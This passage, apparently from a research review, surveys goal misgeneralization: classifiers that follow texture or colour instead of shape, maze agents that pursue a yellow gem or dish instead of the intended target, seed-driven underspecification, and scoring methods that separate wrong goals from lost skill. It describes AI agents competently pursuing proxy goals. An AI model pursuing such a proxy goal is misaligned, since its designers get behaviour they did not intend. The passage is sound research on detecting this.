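When texture was uninformative in training, most errors matched neither cue, as one would expect from a classifier that has trouble reading digits. When texture and digit always agreed in training, almost every error matched the texture. The change was steepest near perfect agreement. When the two disagreed in a quarter of the training images, the digit was still the most common answer.

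Park and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on photographs with a texture laid over them. After training in which the texture was uninformative, the networks named the object in 30.5% of the conflict images and followed texture in 6.8%. After one more pass, through training images in which texture was a strong cue, they named the object in 4.7% and followed texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, they followed texture every time. Breaking up a correlation early in training therefore does not prevent a network from relying on it if it returns later.

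Studies of larger networks often use the cue-conflict test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The usual score is the *shape bias*, n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that this ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither. A network that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that matches them on 80% and 20%.

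A texture bias score can leave out most of a network's answers, because it counts only those that match an image's shape or texture. Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matched the shape in an average of 4% of answers and the texture in 21% when they could give any of their usual answers. These averages would give a texture bias of 84%, although about three quarters of the answers matched neither. Many of the images were also hard for people to recognize. A score like this could come from a strong preference for texture or from networks that mostly can't recognize what the images show.

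A classifier that follows one feature when two conflict may not rely mainly on that feature in ordinary images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed out the texture, and 83% after they shuffled large patches of the image, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% when they shuffled smaller patches, which also destroys local shapes. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The comparison is a little uneven, because by their measurements the smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling small patches leaves less than a fifth of the shape.

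*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes conflict tests as measuring which cue dominates when shape and texture disagree. A tester needs to know this to predict a network's answers on new combinations. But a network that answers by texture may still carry information about shape internally, so its answers don't show that it can't detect shape.

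### Can a classifier have a wrong goal?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learned function from inputs to outputs, and they include several image classifiers among their examples. One was supposed to identify malignant skin lesions but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but all its training pictures of wolves had snow in them, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. They suggest that one can view these classifiers as having the goals of detecting rulers and detecting snow.

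The colour-follower on the nine-cell grid seems to be an even clearer example of competent pursuit of a wrong goal, since it does perfectly in training, then fails at shape on the new cells while classifying every colour correctly. But Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended task under the new conditions. If it isn't, they call the result a capability failure. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

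A colour-follower may not pass this test for shape. Hermann and Lampinen found that the losing feature often remained partly decodable, which suggests that a little tuning could bring it back. However, in some layers of one network, training on colour and shape together left shape harder to decode than in the untrained network, so training gave no head start on shape there. Park and colleagues also got mixed results with photographs overlaid with textures. Classifiers fitted to fixed encoders with a perfectly predictive texture named the object in 11.4% of the conflict images, where guessing would give 10%. They got 35.6% with the texture removed, so the texture had been overriding some ability to recognize objects. But classifiers fitted with an uninformative texture got 65.9% on the same test, so much of the ability was missing.

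Two classifiers that follow colour and give identical answers on every cell could thus differ in kind, one a case of goal misgeneralization and the other a capability failure, depending on how much information about shape each still encodes. The tester can't tell which is which from the grid alone, and would have to tune the network, decode its internal activity or remove the rival cue.

Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers. They acknowledge that goal misgeneralization resembles reliance on unreliable features, and describe both as competent behaviour that fails under new conditions. But they say skill and goals are hard to separate in *supervised learning*, where a model learns from labelled examples. Their example is the debate about adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to give the wrong label. One can see these errors as malfunctions,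 or as correct use of patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice.

The underlying problem is that a classifier only assigns labels, so we have no other behaviour to compare a wrong label with. Shah and colleagues list only one capability for their image classifiers, detecting image features, and the ruler-detector demonstrates it by detecting rulers. They require the task to be non-trivial, which rules out crediting a classifier with the task of producing whatever answers it gives, but this requirement leaves a lot to judgement.

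A correlated split reduces this problem because the experimenter names the rival cues before seeing the results. If a network then scores 100% on colour, nobody can object that the experimenter made up the task to fit its answers. But a network that perfectly follows an unlisted cue may get mediocre scores on all the listed ones, which may be what happened with the faces.

Capability failure and competent pursuit of a wrong goal are even harder to tell apart outside toy images. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in realistic settings, a wrong goal may often cause a loss of capability too. It also argues that researchers can't yet show conclusively that the system in any published example learned a correlated goal. Ngo and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for policies, and require behaviour that competently advances a "high-level goal". Naming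 the colour of a flat shape hardly meets that requirement.

Calling the network that follows colour a case of goal misgeneralization is defensible if there is separate evidence that it could have named the shapes. But the word "goal" adds little here, since saying that the network has the goal of naming colours predicts the same answers as saying that it follows the colour cue. The word adds more when applied to an agent, because an agent with a goal should reach the same outcome by different routes when its surroundings change.

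### What this offers the study of agents

The classifier results are most useful as a source of candidate proxies. If an agent's target appears as a coloured shape, the results suggest testing colour first, and testing features that usually match the target as well as those that always do. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features, and their maze agents tended to choose colour over shape. Before training an agent, a researcher could run some of its observations through the untrained network, find the features easiest to decode, and design test levels in which those features and the intended target lead to different places.

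Such a list would be incomplete, because agents can also learn proxies that have no counterpart in a classifier. Langosco and colleagues expect some proxies to be attractive because they are *denser* than the intended goal, meaning they provide feedback more often. In an ordinary image-labelling task, every training image has a label, so no cue has this advantage. Other proxies are the places where an agent usually finds its reward, or the things it usually collects on the way, and colour and shape can't stand in for these either.

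Most importantly, the classifier experiments lack a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the label. An agent that heads for the wrong object still has to navigate to it, so a tester can count its collisions and wasted moves without first deciding which object was right.

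## Maze agents made to choose between colour and shape

The number of steps an agent takes to reach an object in a maze can serve as a measure of skill, which the classifier experiments lack. Three groups of researchers have used mazes to make agents choose between colour and shape. They trained agents to reach an object with one colour and one shape, then tested them on objects that shared only one of those features with it.

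These maze experiments bear more directly on goal misgeneralization than any other toy results on combinations of features, because the agent needs the same skill whichever object it heads for. The objects appear at random positions, so a location can't serve as the proxy goal, and the agent has to choose between visual features.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues adapted Maze, a Procgen game that generates a new layout for every level. The agent, drawn as a mouse, receives an image of the maze and moves one square at a time. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, earning 10 points for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position and nothing otherwise. At test, the researchers replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line.

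The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This count excludes cases where the only path to the gem crossed the red line, because touching the line there doesn't show which one the agent preferred. With so few trials, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The agent also got stuck in a corner occasionally, so it had lost some of its skill.

Whether 89% is a bad result depends on what the designer wanted. The training reward was the same for "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing", and the test contains no yellow line. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, but if it was meant to collect yellow objects, it did well. A tester therefore has to write down the intended goal before running such a test.

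Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several training seeds (the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and training examples). They did not investigate why this agent favoured colour.

### A plot of preference against skill

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question with the same code. They found that the original maze did not give the two objects an equal chance, partly because the line often vanished when the game shrank the image for the agent. They therefore built a simpler maze that is always 5 × 5 squares and has no dead ends, so neither object can block the only route to the other. The lines and gems have pure colours, and touching either one ends the episode. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead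 of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents for each set-up, changing only the training seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They plotted each agent as a dot, with average episode length on the horizontal axis and the share of levels in which the agent touched a given object first on the vertical axis.

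A trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random takes 96. The random agent still usually reaches an object before the episode times out, so reaching one is not by itself a sign of skill.

An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, which makes its preference harder to measure. To find out how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore count reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

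The table applies these reference points to four invented agents. The intended goal is to reach the line, and the test maze contains a red line and a yellow gem.

| Agent | Touches the gem first | Average steps | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 4.2 | Skilled, full preference for the gem: goal misgeneralization |
| B | 22% | 4.5 | Skilled, full preference for the line: the intended behaviour |
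| C | 51% | 4.1 | Skilled, no preference |
| D | 49% | 93 | About as slow as random movement: capability failure |

A tester who recorded only their choices could not tell agents C and D apart. Agent C walks straight to an object on every level, perhaps to whichever is nearer. Its behaviour fits the goal "reach anything that is yellow or a line", which would have led to the same moves in training as the intended goal. Its failures are therefore closer to goal misgeneralization than to capability failure, even though it shows no preference for the wrong object.

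A score far above 80% also needs an explanation, because accidental contact should prevent it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found such scores when agents trained on a red line had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one. They suggest that these agents may have mistaken the other line for a wall and walked around it.

The average number of steps can mislead too. Suppose an agent takes 4 steps on 60% of the levels and gets stuck on the rest until the episode times out at 500. Its average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 500 = 202 steps, which looks worse than random, although it navigates perfectly on most levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say this rarely happened.

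### The colour channel behind the choice

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem. Several resembled agent C. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. This is odd if the agents simply care more about colour than shape, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

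Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that starts from how the network receives an image. The input is three grids of numbers, called *colour channels*, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green and no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using a single channel.

In a maze with a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem and goes there, so it seems to prefer colour. It can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, and of these the line has the familiar shape. If the agent goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape, although its way of finding objects has not changed. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the opposite, choosing the red line over the gem but the gem over the green line.

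This would explain why the agents split over the green line, but not why so few preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly distributed among the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, about as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

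If the channel drives the choice, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They tended to, with an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. Agent-8894, named for its seed, was a clear exception. It preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape as well as a colour.

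Another of their results fits the explanation badly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. This target shows up only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical to it. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents should therefore have chosen the line, but they split roughly evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. One guess is that the yellow line's green component made some agents avoid it, since these agents seemed to avoid green lines as if they were walls.

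The colour channel is thus a good explanation for much of what the agents trained on yellow lines did, but it doesn't fully explain how these agents choose. This explanation also shows that a designer's list of features may not match the network's. The designer treats colour as one feature, but the network receives three numbers for each pixel. A red line differs from the yellow training line in one of these numbers, and a blue line differs in all three.

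### Same training, different seeds

The yellow-line task has more than one solution, just as the flight-booking choices fitted two sets of weights. This problem is usually called *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training conditions.

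D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with failures where the data lead every model to the same mistake. In one case they cite, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous. A network could get the best possible score only by using the marks, so any well-trained copy would have the same defect. Underspecification makes the copies disagree, so researchers can detect it by retraining a model with new seeds and comparing the results under changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues did this for models that handle photographs, medical images, text and health records, and found disagreement in all four areas.

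The maze agents show the same thing in reinforcement learning. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed all learned to reach the yellow line. When given a green line and a yellow gem, some went skilfully to the line and others to the gem. If the designer wanted the agents to reach lines, the seed alone determined whether goal misgeneralization occurred.

The seed can have a very large effect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The test strings had as many opening brackets as closing ones, but the brackets did not nest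 properly.

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy under the training conditions. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. The number of layers and a training setting called weight decay made the most difference. But some networks that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training examples, had test accuracies more than 90 percentage points apart.

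Another 18 networks classified the test strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have given the wrong answer on about a quarter of the training strings, so the networks can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues think it was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A tester who listed the rules that fit the training data would have missed this one.

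Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White shows up in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-channel colour (red, green or blue). Agent-2505 was skilled in every test and had no colour preference.

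Measuring 512 agents in 22 ways each will always turn up something unusual. But each preference comes from 1,000 levels, which puts its standard error below 2 percentage points, so a strong preference like Agent-439's is not a fluke of the test levels. Agent-6406's weaker preferences may be. It slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this cycle to chance. They describe the outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500. That figure is based on a single agent for any one behaviour, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

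These results are compatible with the consistency that Langosco and colleagues report, because most seeds produced agents that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A few training runs can easily miss the exceptions. If 5% of seeds produce an agent with a different preference, there is a 77% chance that five runs will include no such agent. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 agent in 500, even 100 runs have only an 18% chance of including a case.

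### Training on two goals in sequence

The agents discussed so far were each trained on one goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what an agent pursues after training on one goal and then another. This is relevant to large AI systems, which developers often train in several stages.

The mazes are 8 × 8 squares. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Episodes last at most 200 steps. The 12 goal objects combine a colour (black, red or blue) with a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each red or black object. This gave them 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents with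 a second object in the maze that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They then tried to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a score, using the Elo system from chess. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

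P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

The probability that one object beats another is 50% when their scores are equal and 91% when it leads by 400 points. Brown and Young treat "neither" as another competitor, with its score fixed at zero. If an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20, they count three matches: A beats B 75% of the time, A beats "neither" 75% of the time, and B ties with "neither". A negative score means that the agent would reach nothing more often than it would reach that object. Most objects had negative scores, so the agents did not just run to whatever was in the maze.

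Scores like these can describe an agent well only if its choices are consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young tested for consistency by fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Training never required the agents to rank objects, so this is good evidence that their behaviour on new pairs was not erratic. It does not show why an object ranks low, since an agent might ignore an object because it can't make it out.

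On average, shape influenced what the one-stage agents pursued more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, probably because the walls are also black. But individual agents differed. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

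On average, agents trained in two stages still favoured the features rewarded in the first stage. For example, one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Two-stage agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that starts the second stage already going to red objects can earn the reward without learning much about crosses. In some of these cases, Brown and Young saw no drop in reward when the goal changed. A designer who watched only the reward might conclude that the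 agent had learned the new goal, when it was still mostly following part of the old one.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from the list of its training goals. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

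Write φ for the features of an object, as a list of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. The model gives the object a value

v = φ · Sw,

where w holds the ten changing numbers. S is a fixed table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others. Faced with objects a and b, the simulated agent reaches a with probability

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

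where the 1 stands for reaching neither. If the goal object is alone in the maze, this gives a probability p = e^v / (e^v + 1) of reaching it. Training then consists of adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The term h(p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, so it keeps p from reaching 1. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which makes the final value 1.43 and p about 81%. The simulation's second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

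A simplified calculation shows how this reproduces the results for the red diamond and red cross. The fitted table implies learning strengths of about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. Suppose all values start at zero and features don't affect each other. Each stage then raises the goal's value to 1.43, and the goal's two features share the increase in proportion to their learning strengths.

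| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.81 because of its colour, so the second stage can add only 0.63 more. The cross shape ends up with less than half the value it gets from training on the red cross alone, while the diamond shape keeps everything it gained. The simulated agent values a red diamond (about 1.64) more than a red cross (1.43), its most recent goal.

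The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of pairs, with near-ties again left out. Accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young removed the "neither" outcomes and compared only the two objects, which is a better measure of how well the model predicts preferences between objects.

These percentages come from the agents that the researchers used to fit the model, but the model did nearly as well on agents left out of the fitting. Its average prediction error (where zero is perfect) was 0.153 for those agents, compared with 0.151 for the full set and 0.368 for a model that gives all three outcomes equal chances. A version fitted only to one-stage agents had an error of 0.185 on two-stage agents, compared with 0.378 for the equal-chances model.

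The full model got 87.71% of the pairs right. On the same measure, a version that used both goals but ignored their order got 87.10%, and a version that considered only the last goal got 77.28%. The goals an agent has trained on therefore matter a good deal, while their order matters mainly when they share a feature. The ten numbers describe behaviour, and the experiment does not show that anything in the networks corresponds to them.

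### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square in the agent's image | As little as 2–3 pixels | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 coloured shapes, singly or in sequence |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per goal |
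| Agents per training set-up | Several | 100 or more | 1 |
| Stronger feature | Colour | Colour against a red line, mixed against a green line | Shape on average |

The small size of the objects may partly explain why agents chose colour over shape. In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered at most a few pixels, which leaves little shape to recognize. Brown and Young's objects are large enough to tell a cross from a ring. But the shapes are also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, where most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so size can't be the whole explanation.

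The colours of the background and objects may matter more. Against a black background, an object of the wrong colour can be invisible in the colour channel that the agent relies on, even if its shape is familiar. Brown and Young's agents learned to find black objects, so their floor can't have been black. If it was light, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent could learn to find crosses there whatever their colour. Some agents also had black goals, which they could hardly learn to find without learning the shape.

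The result also depends on which colours and shapes are used. In Brown and Young's fitted model, red is stronger than the diamond but weaker than the ring, plus and cross. If they had used only red and blue diamonds as goals, they might well have reported a preference for colour. Langosco and colleagues tested one colour and one shape against one alternative each, so their 89% is weak evidence about colours and shapes in general.

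Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their use of convolutional networks, which earlier studies had found to favour shape over colour. That can't be the full explanation, because the agents in the other two experiments also used convolutional networks, as did some of the classifiers that followed colour when colour and shape always agreed in training. The networks differ in design, though, and the shorter training in Brown and Young's experiment may also have had an effect.

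Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the overall strength of shape, which is an average over many agents. They are a bigger problem for comparisons between individual agents, such as the one trained on a red cross and the one trained on a red diamond, because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Their argument that using many similar training sequences does much the same job as repeating each one with different seeds is reasonable for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much two agents can differ after identical training.

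None of these experiments varied the rendering, the network and the length of training separately, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. A direct test would be to train agents on Brown and Young's objects against both black and light floors, with many seeds for each. If agents preferred shape on the light floor but colour on the black one, the preference would depend largely on how the maze was drawn.

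## Measuring whether skill survived the change

Counting steps was enough to tell skilled agents from broken ones in the 5 × 5 mazes, because those mazes always had an open route to both objects. Larger environments have blocked routes, enemies and levels of very different lengths, so a tester needs several scores there. It makes sense to collect them in this order:

1. The score on levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same behaviour. If it is low, the agent had little skill to lose.
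2. The intended score on levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. If it is still high, the change did no harm.
3. The proxy score on those same levels, which is what the agent would have earned if the designer had rewarded the proxy goal. A high proxy score shows that the agent is still skilled.
4. Baselines, which show how much an agent would score by acting at random or by touching the target on its way to something else.

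How much skill has to survive depends partly on how we define capability. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every possible shift in its environment. No finite test can establish that, so a tester has to choose a weaker standard, preferably before seeing the scores.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

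Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise meaning to "levels where the two goals differ". Write V(π; θ) for the average return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and V′(π; θ) for its return under the proxy goal. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

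argmax V′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ),

so that every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than a chosen amount C.

The definition covers only the intended return an agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal, not the proxy return it loses by pursuing the intended goal. This suits the definition's purpose, because training on non-distinguishing levels never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal perfectly.

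It also explains why the training score is a poor guide. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy goal gets the best possible return on all the other levels, so its average is at most α below the optimum. If 1 training level in 100 is distinguishing, the agent loses at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of a perfect score can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

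### The cheese and the dish

In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, a mouse moves through a maze containing a piece of cheese and a dish, and it earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The maze is a 13 × 13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In the non-distinguishing levels, the cheese is on the dish, so a mouse heading for either object should take the same path. In the distinguishing levels, the generator places the two objects independently. An episode ends when the mouse touches either object or after 128 steps.

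The agent receives the maze as a stack of binary grids. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, but six identical grids mark the dish. The researchers added the extra copies to make the dish easier to learn and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. With a single dish grid, even standard training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. The experiment is therefore a good demonstration of how to detect a wrong goal, but it is weak evidence of how often one would arise without the extra grids.

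Because reaching either object ends the episode, no episode can count towards both scores, except on the rare level where both objects land on the same square. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 60% of episodes and the dish in 30%, it reached neither in the remaining 10%, and those are the episodes where its skill may have failed.

Blocked routes complicate this. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets an intended score of zero, and the level counts as non-distinguishing even though the objects are apart. A level where walls cut off only the dish counts as distinguishing, but a mouse that pursues the dish can't reach it and may look incompetent. Testers should therefore measure skill on levels with open routes to both objects.

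### Four policies and three scores

The table gives invented scores for four policies in such a maze, as percentages of levels. When the cheese is on the dish, a mouse that moves at random reaches them in 10% of levels. When they are apart, it reaches the cheese first in 8% of levels and the dish first in another 8%.

| Policy | Cheese on dish: reaches them | Apart: reaches the cheese | Apart: reaches the dish |
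|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended goal | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| Pursues the proxy goal | 98 | 8 | 90 |
| Broken by the change | 98 | 8 | 8 |
| Never trained well | 10 | 8 | 8 |

A tester who left out any one column would confuse two of these policies. Without the first column, the last two rows are identical, and the tester might conclude that the change destroyed a skill the agent never had. The broken policy looks the same as the one that pursues the intended goal if the cheese score is missing, and the same as the one that pursues the proxy goal if the dish score is missing.

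A policy with no preference between the objects, like agent C in the 5 × 5 mazes, might score 98, 49 and 49. The last two scores add up to 98, so it has kept its skill.

The diagnosis in the "broken" row is the least certain, because a mouse that skilfully headed for something else, such as a particular corner, could also score about 8 and 8. Langosco and colleagues' formal test of goal-directed behaviour covers some of these cases, since the tester doesn't have to guess the goal. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some square, with every square equally likely in advance. The second is that it follows a fixed rule that picks each move based on what is directly ahead.

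Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. The test put the probability that the behaviour was goal-directed at 0.9999 for paths that led to a target's old position after the target had moved, and at 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers had scripted these paths to represent the two failures, so the result shows only that the test works on clear cases. They also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. A simpler check is to plot where the mouse spends its time and see whether it keeps ending up in the same kind of place.

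### How the three scores worked in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three environments on mixtures of the two kinds of level. The standard method keeps the mixture fixed throughout training. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then measured each agent's intended score on 256 distinguishing levels.

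| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training stops failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

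In the last environment, the agent earns a point for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good policy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

The thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested only a few widely spaced shares of distinguishing levels. The thresholds also depend on the length of training. In the dish maze, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels failed after 200 million steps but gradually improved with more training. Agents trained with smaller shares still failed after 1.5 billion steps.

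To check for a loss of skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the other two scores. With standard training, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels for nearly every mixture. On distinguishing levels, their proxy scores were high when their intended scores were low, so agents that rarely reached the cheese often reached the dish or the corner. This is good evidence that they could still navigate.

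The evidence is weaker for keys and chests, where the researchers found it hard to define a proxy score and reported the average number of keys the agent was carrying. A level has at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests the agent collects too many. But an agent may pick up spare keys that happen to lie on its route, and the average doesn't show how well it moves around the maze.

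Agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels, except those that had trained only on levels with many keys and few chests. These agents did poorly when keys were scarce, because those levels were new to them. A tester should therefore measure the original skill on levels like those in training, whichever kind they are.

Results from another method, *regret-based* training, support the diagnosis indirectly. An agent's *regret* on a level is the difference between the best possible return and its own. The method keeps selecting levels with high estimated regret for further training. In most cases, it selected distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original mixture, as one would expect if the agents' losses were concentrated there. In the corner maze, when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, all versions of this method succeeded and standard training failed. Both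 methods used the same network design and number of training steps, so the task was not too hard for such a network. This doesn't show that the agents that failed could have reached the cheese without further training.

Another of their experiments produced agents like those in the "never trained well" row. The researchers changed the method to select the levels with the lowest returns. In the corner maze, the changed method mostly chose levels where walls made the cheese unreachable, so the agents had little to learn from. They did badly on both kinds of level. Someone who looked only at the distinguishing levels could have mistaken their failure for goal misgeneralization.

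### The best possible score can change too

In the corner maze, walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of non-distinguishing levels, because a corner is easy to block, but in only about 7% of distinguishing levels, where the cheese can be anywhere. A perfect agent would therefore reach the cheese in about 82% of non-distinguishing levels and 93% of distinguishing ones. An agent that scored 82% on both would appear to have lost no skill, but it would have reached the cheese in only 88% of the distinguishing levels where that was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using the scores of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as the realistic maximum for those levels.

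Their scoring also says little about speed. An agent that reaches the cheese on step d earns a return of

0.999^(d − 1),

which is 0.98 for arriving on step 20 and 0.91 for arriving on step 100. An agent that became five times slower would lose less than a tenth of its score, so the number of steps is worth reporting separately.

### CoinRun and its two kinds of failure

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random accessible places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

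They then trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins, and counted two kinds of failure:

- In a *failure of capability*, the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

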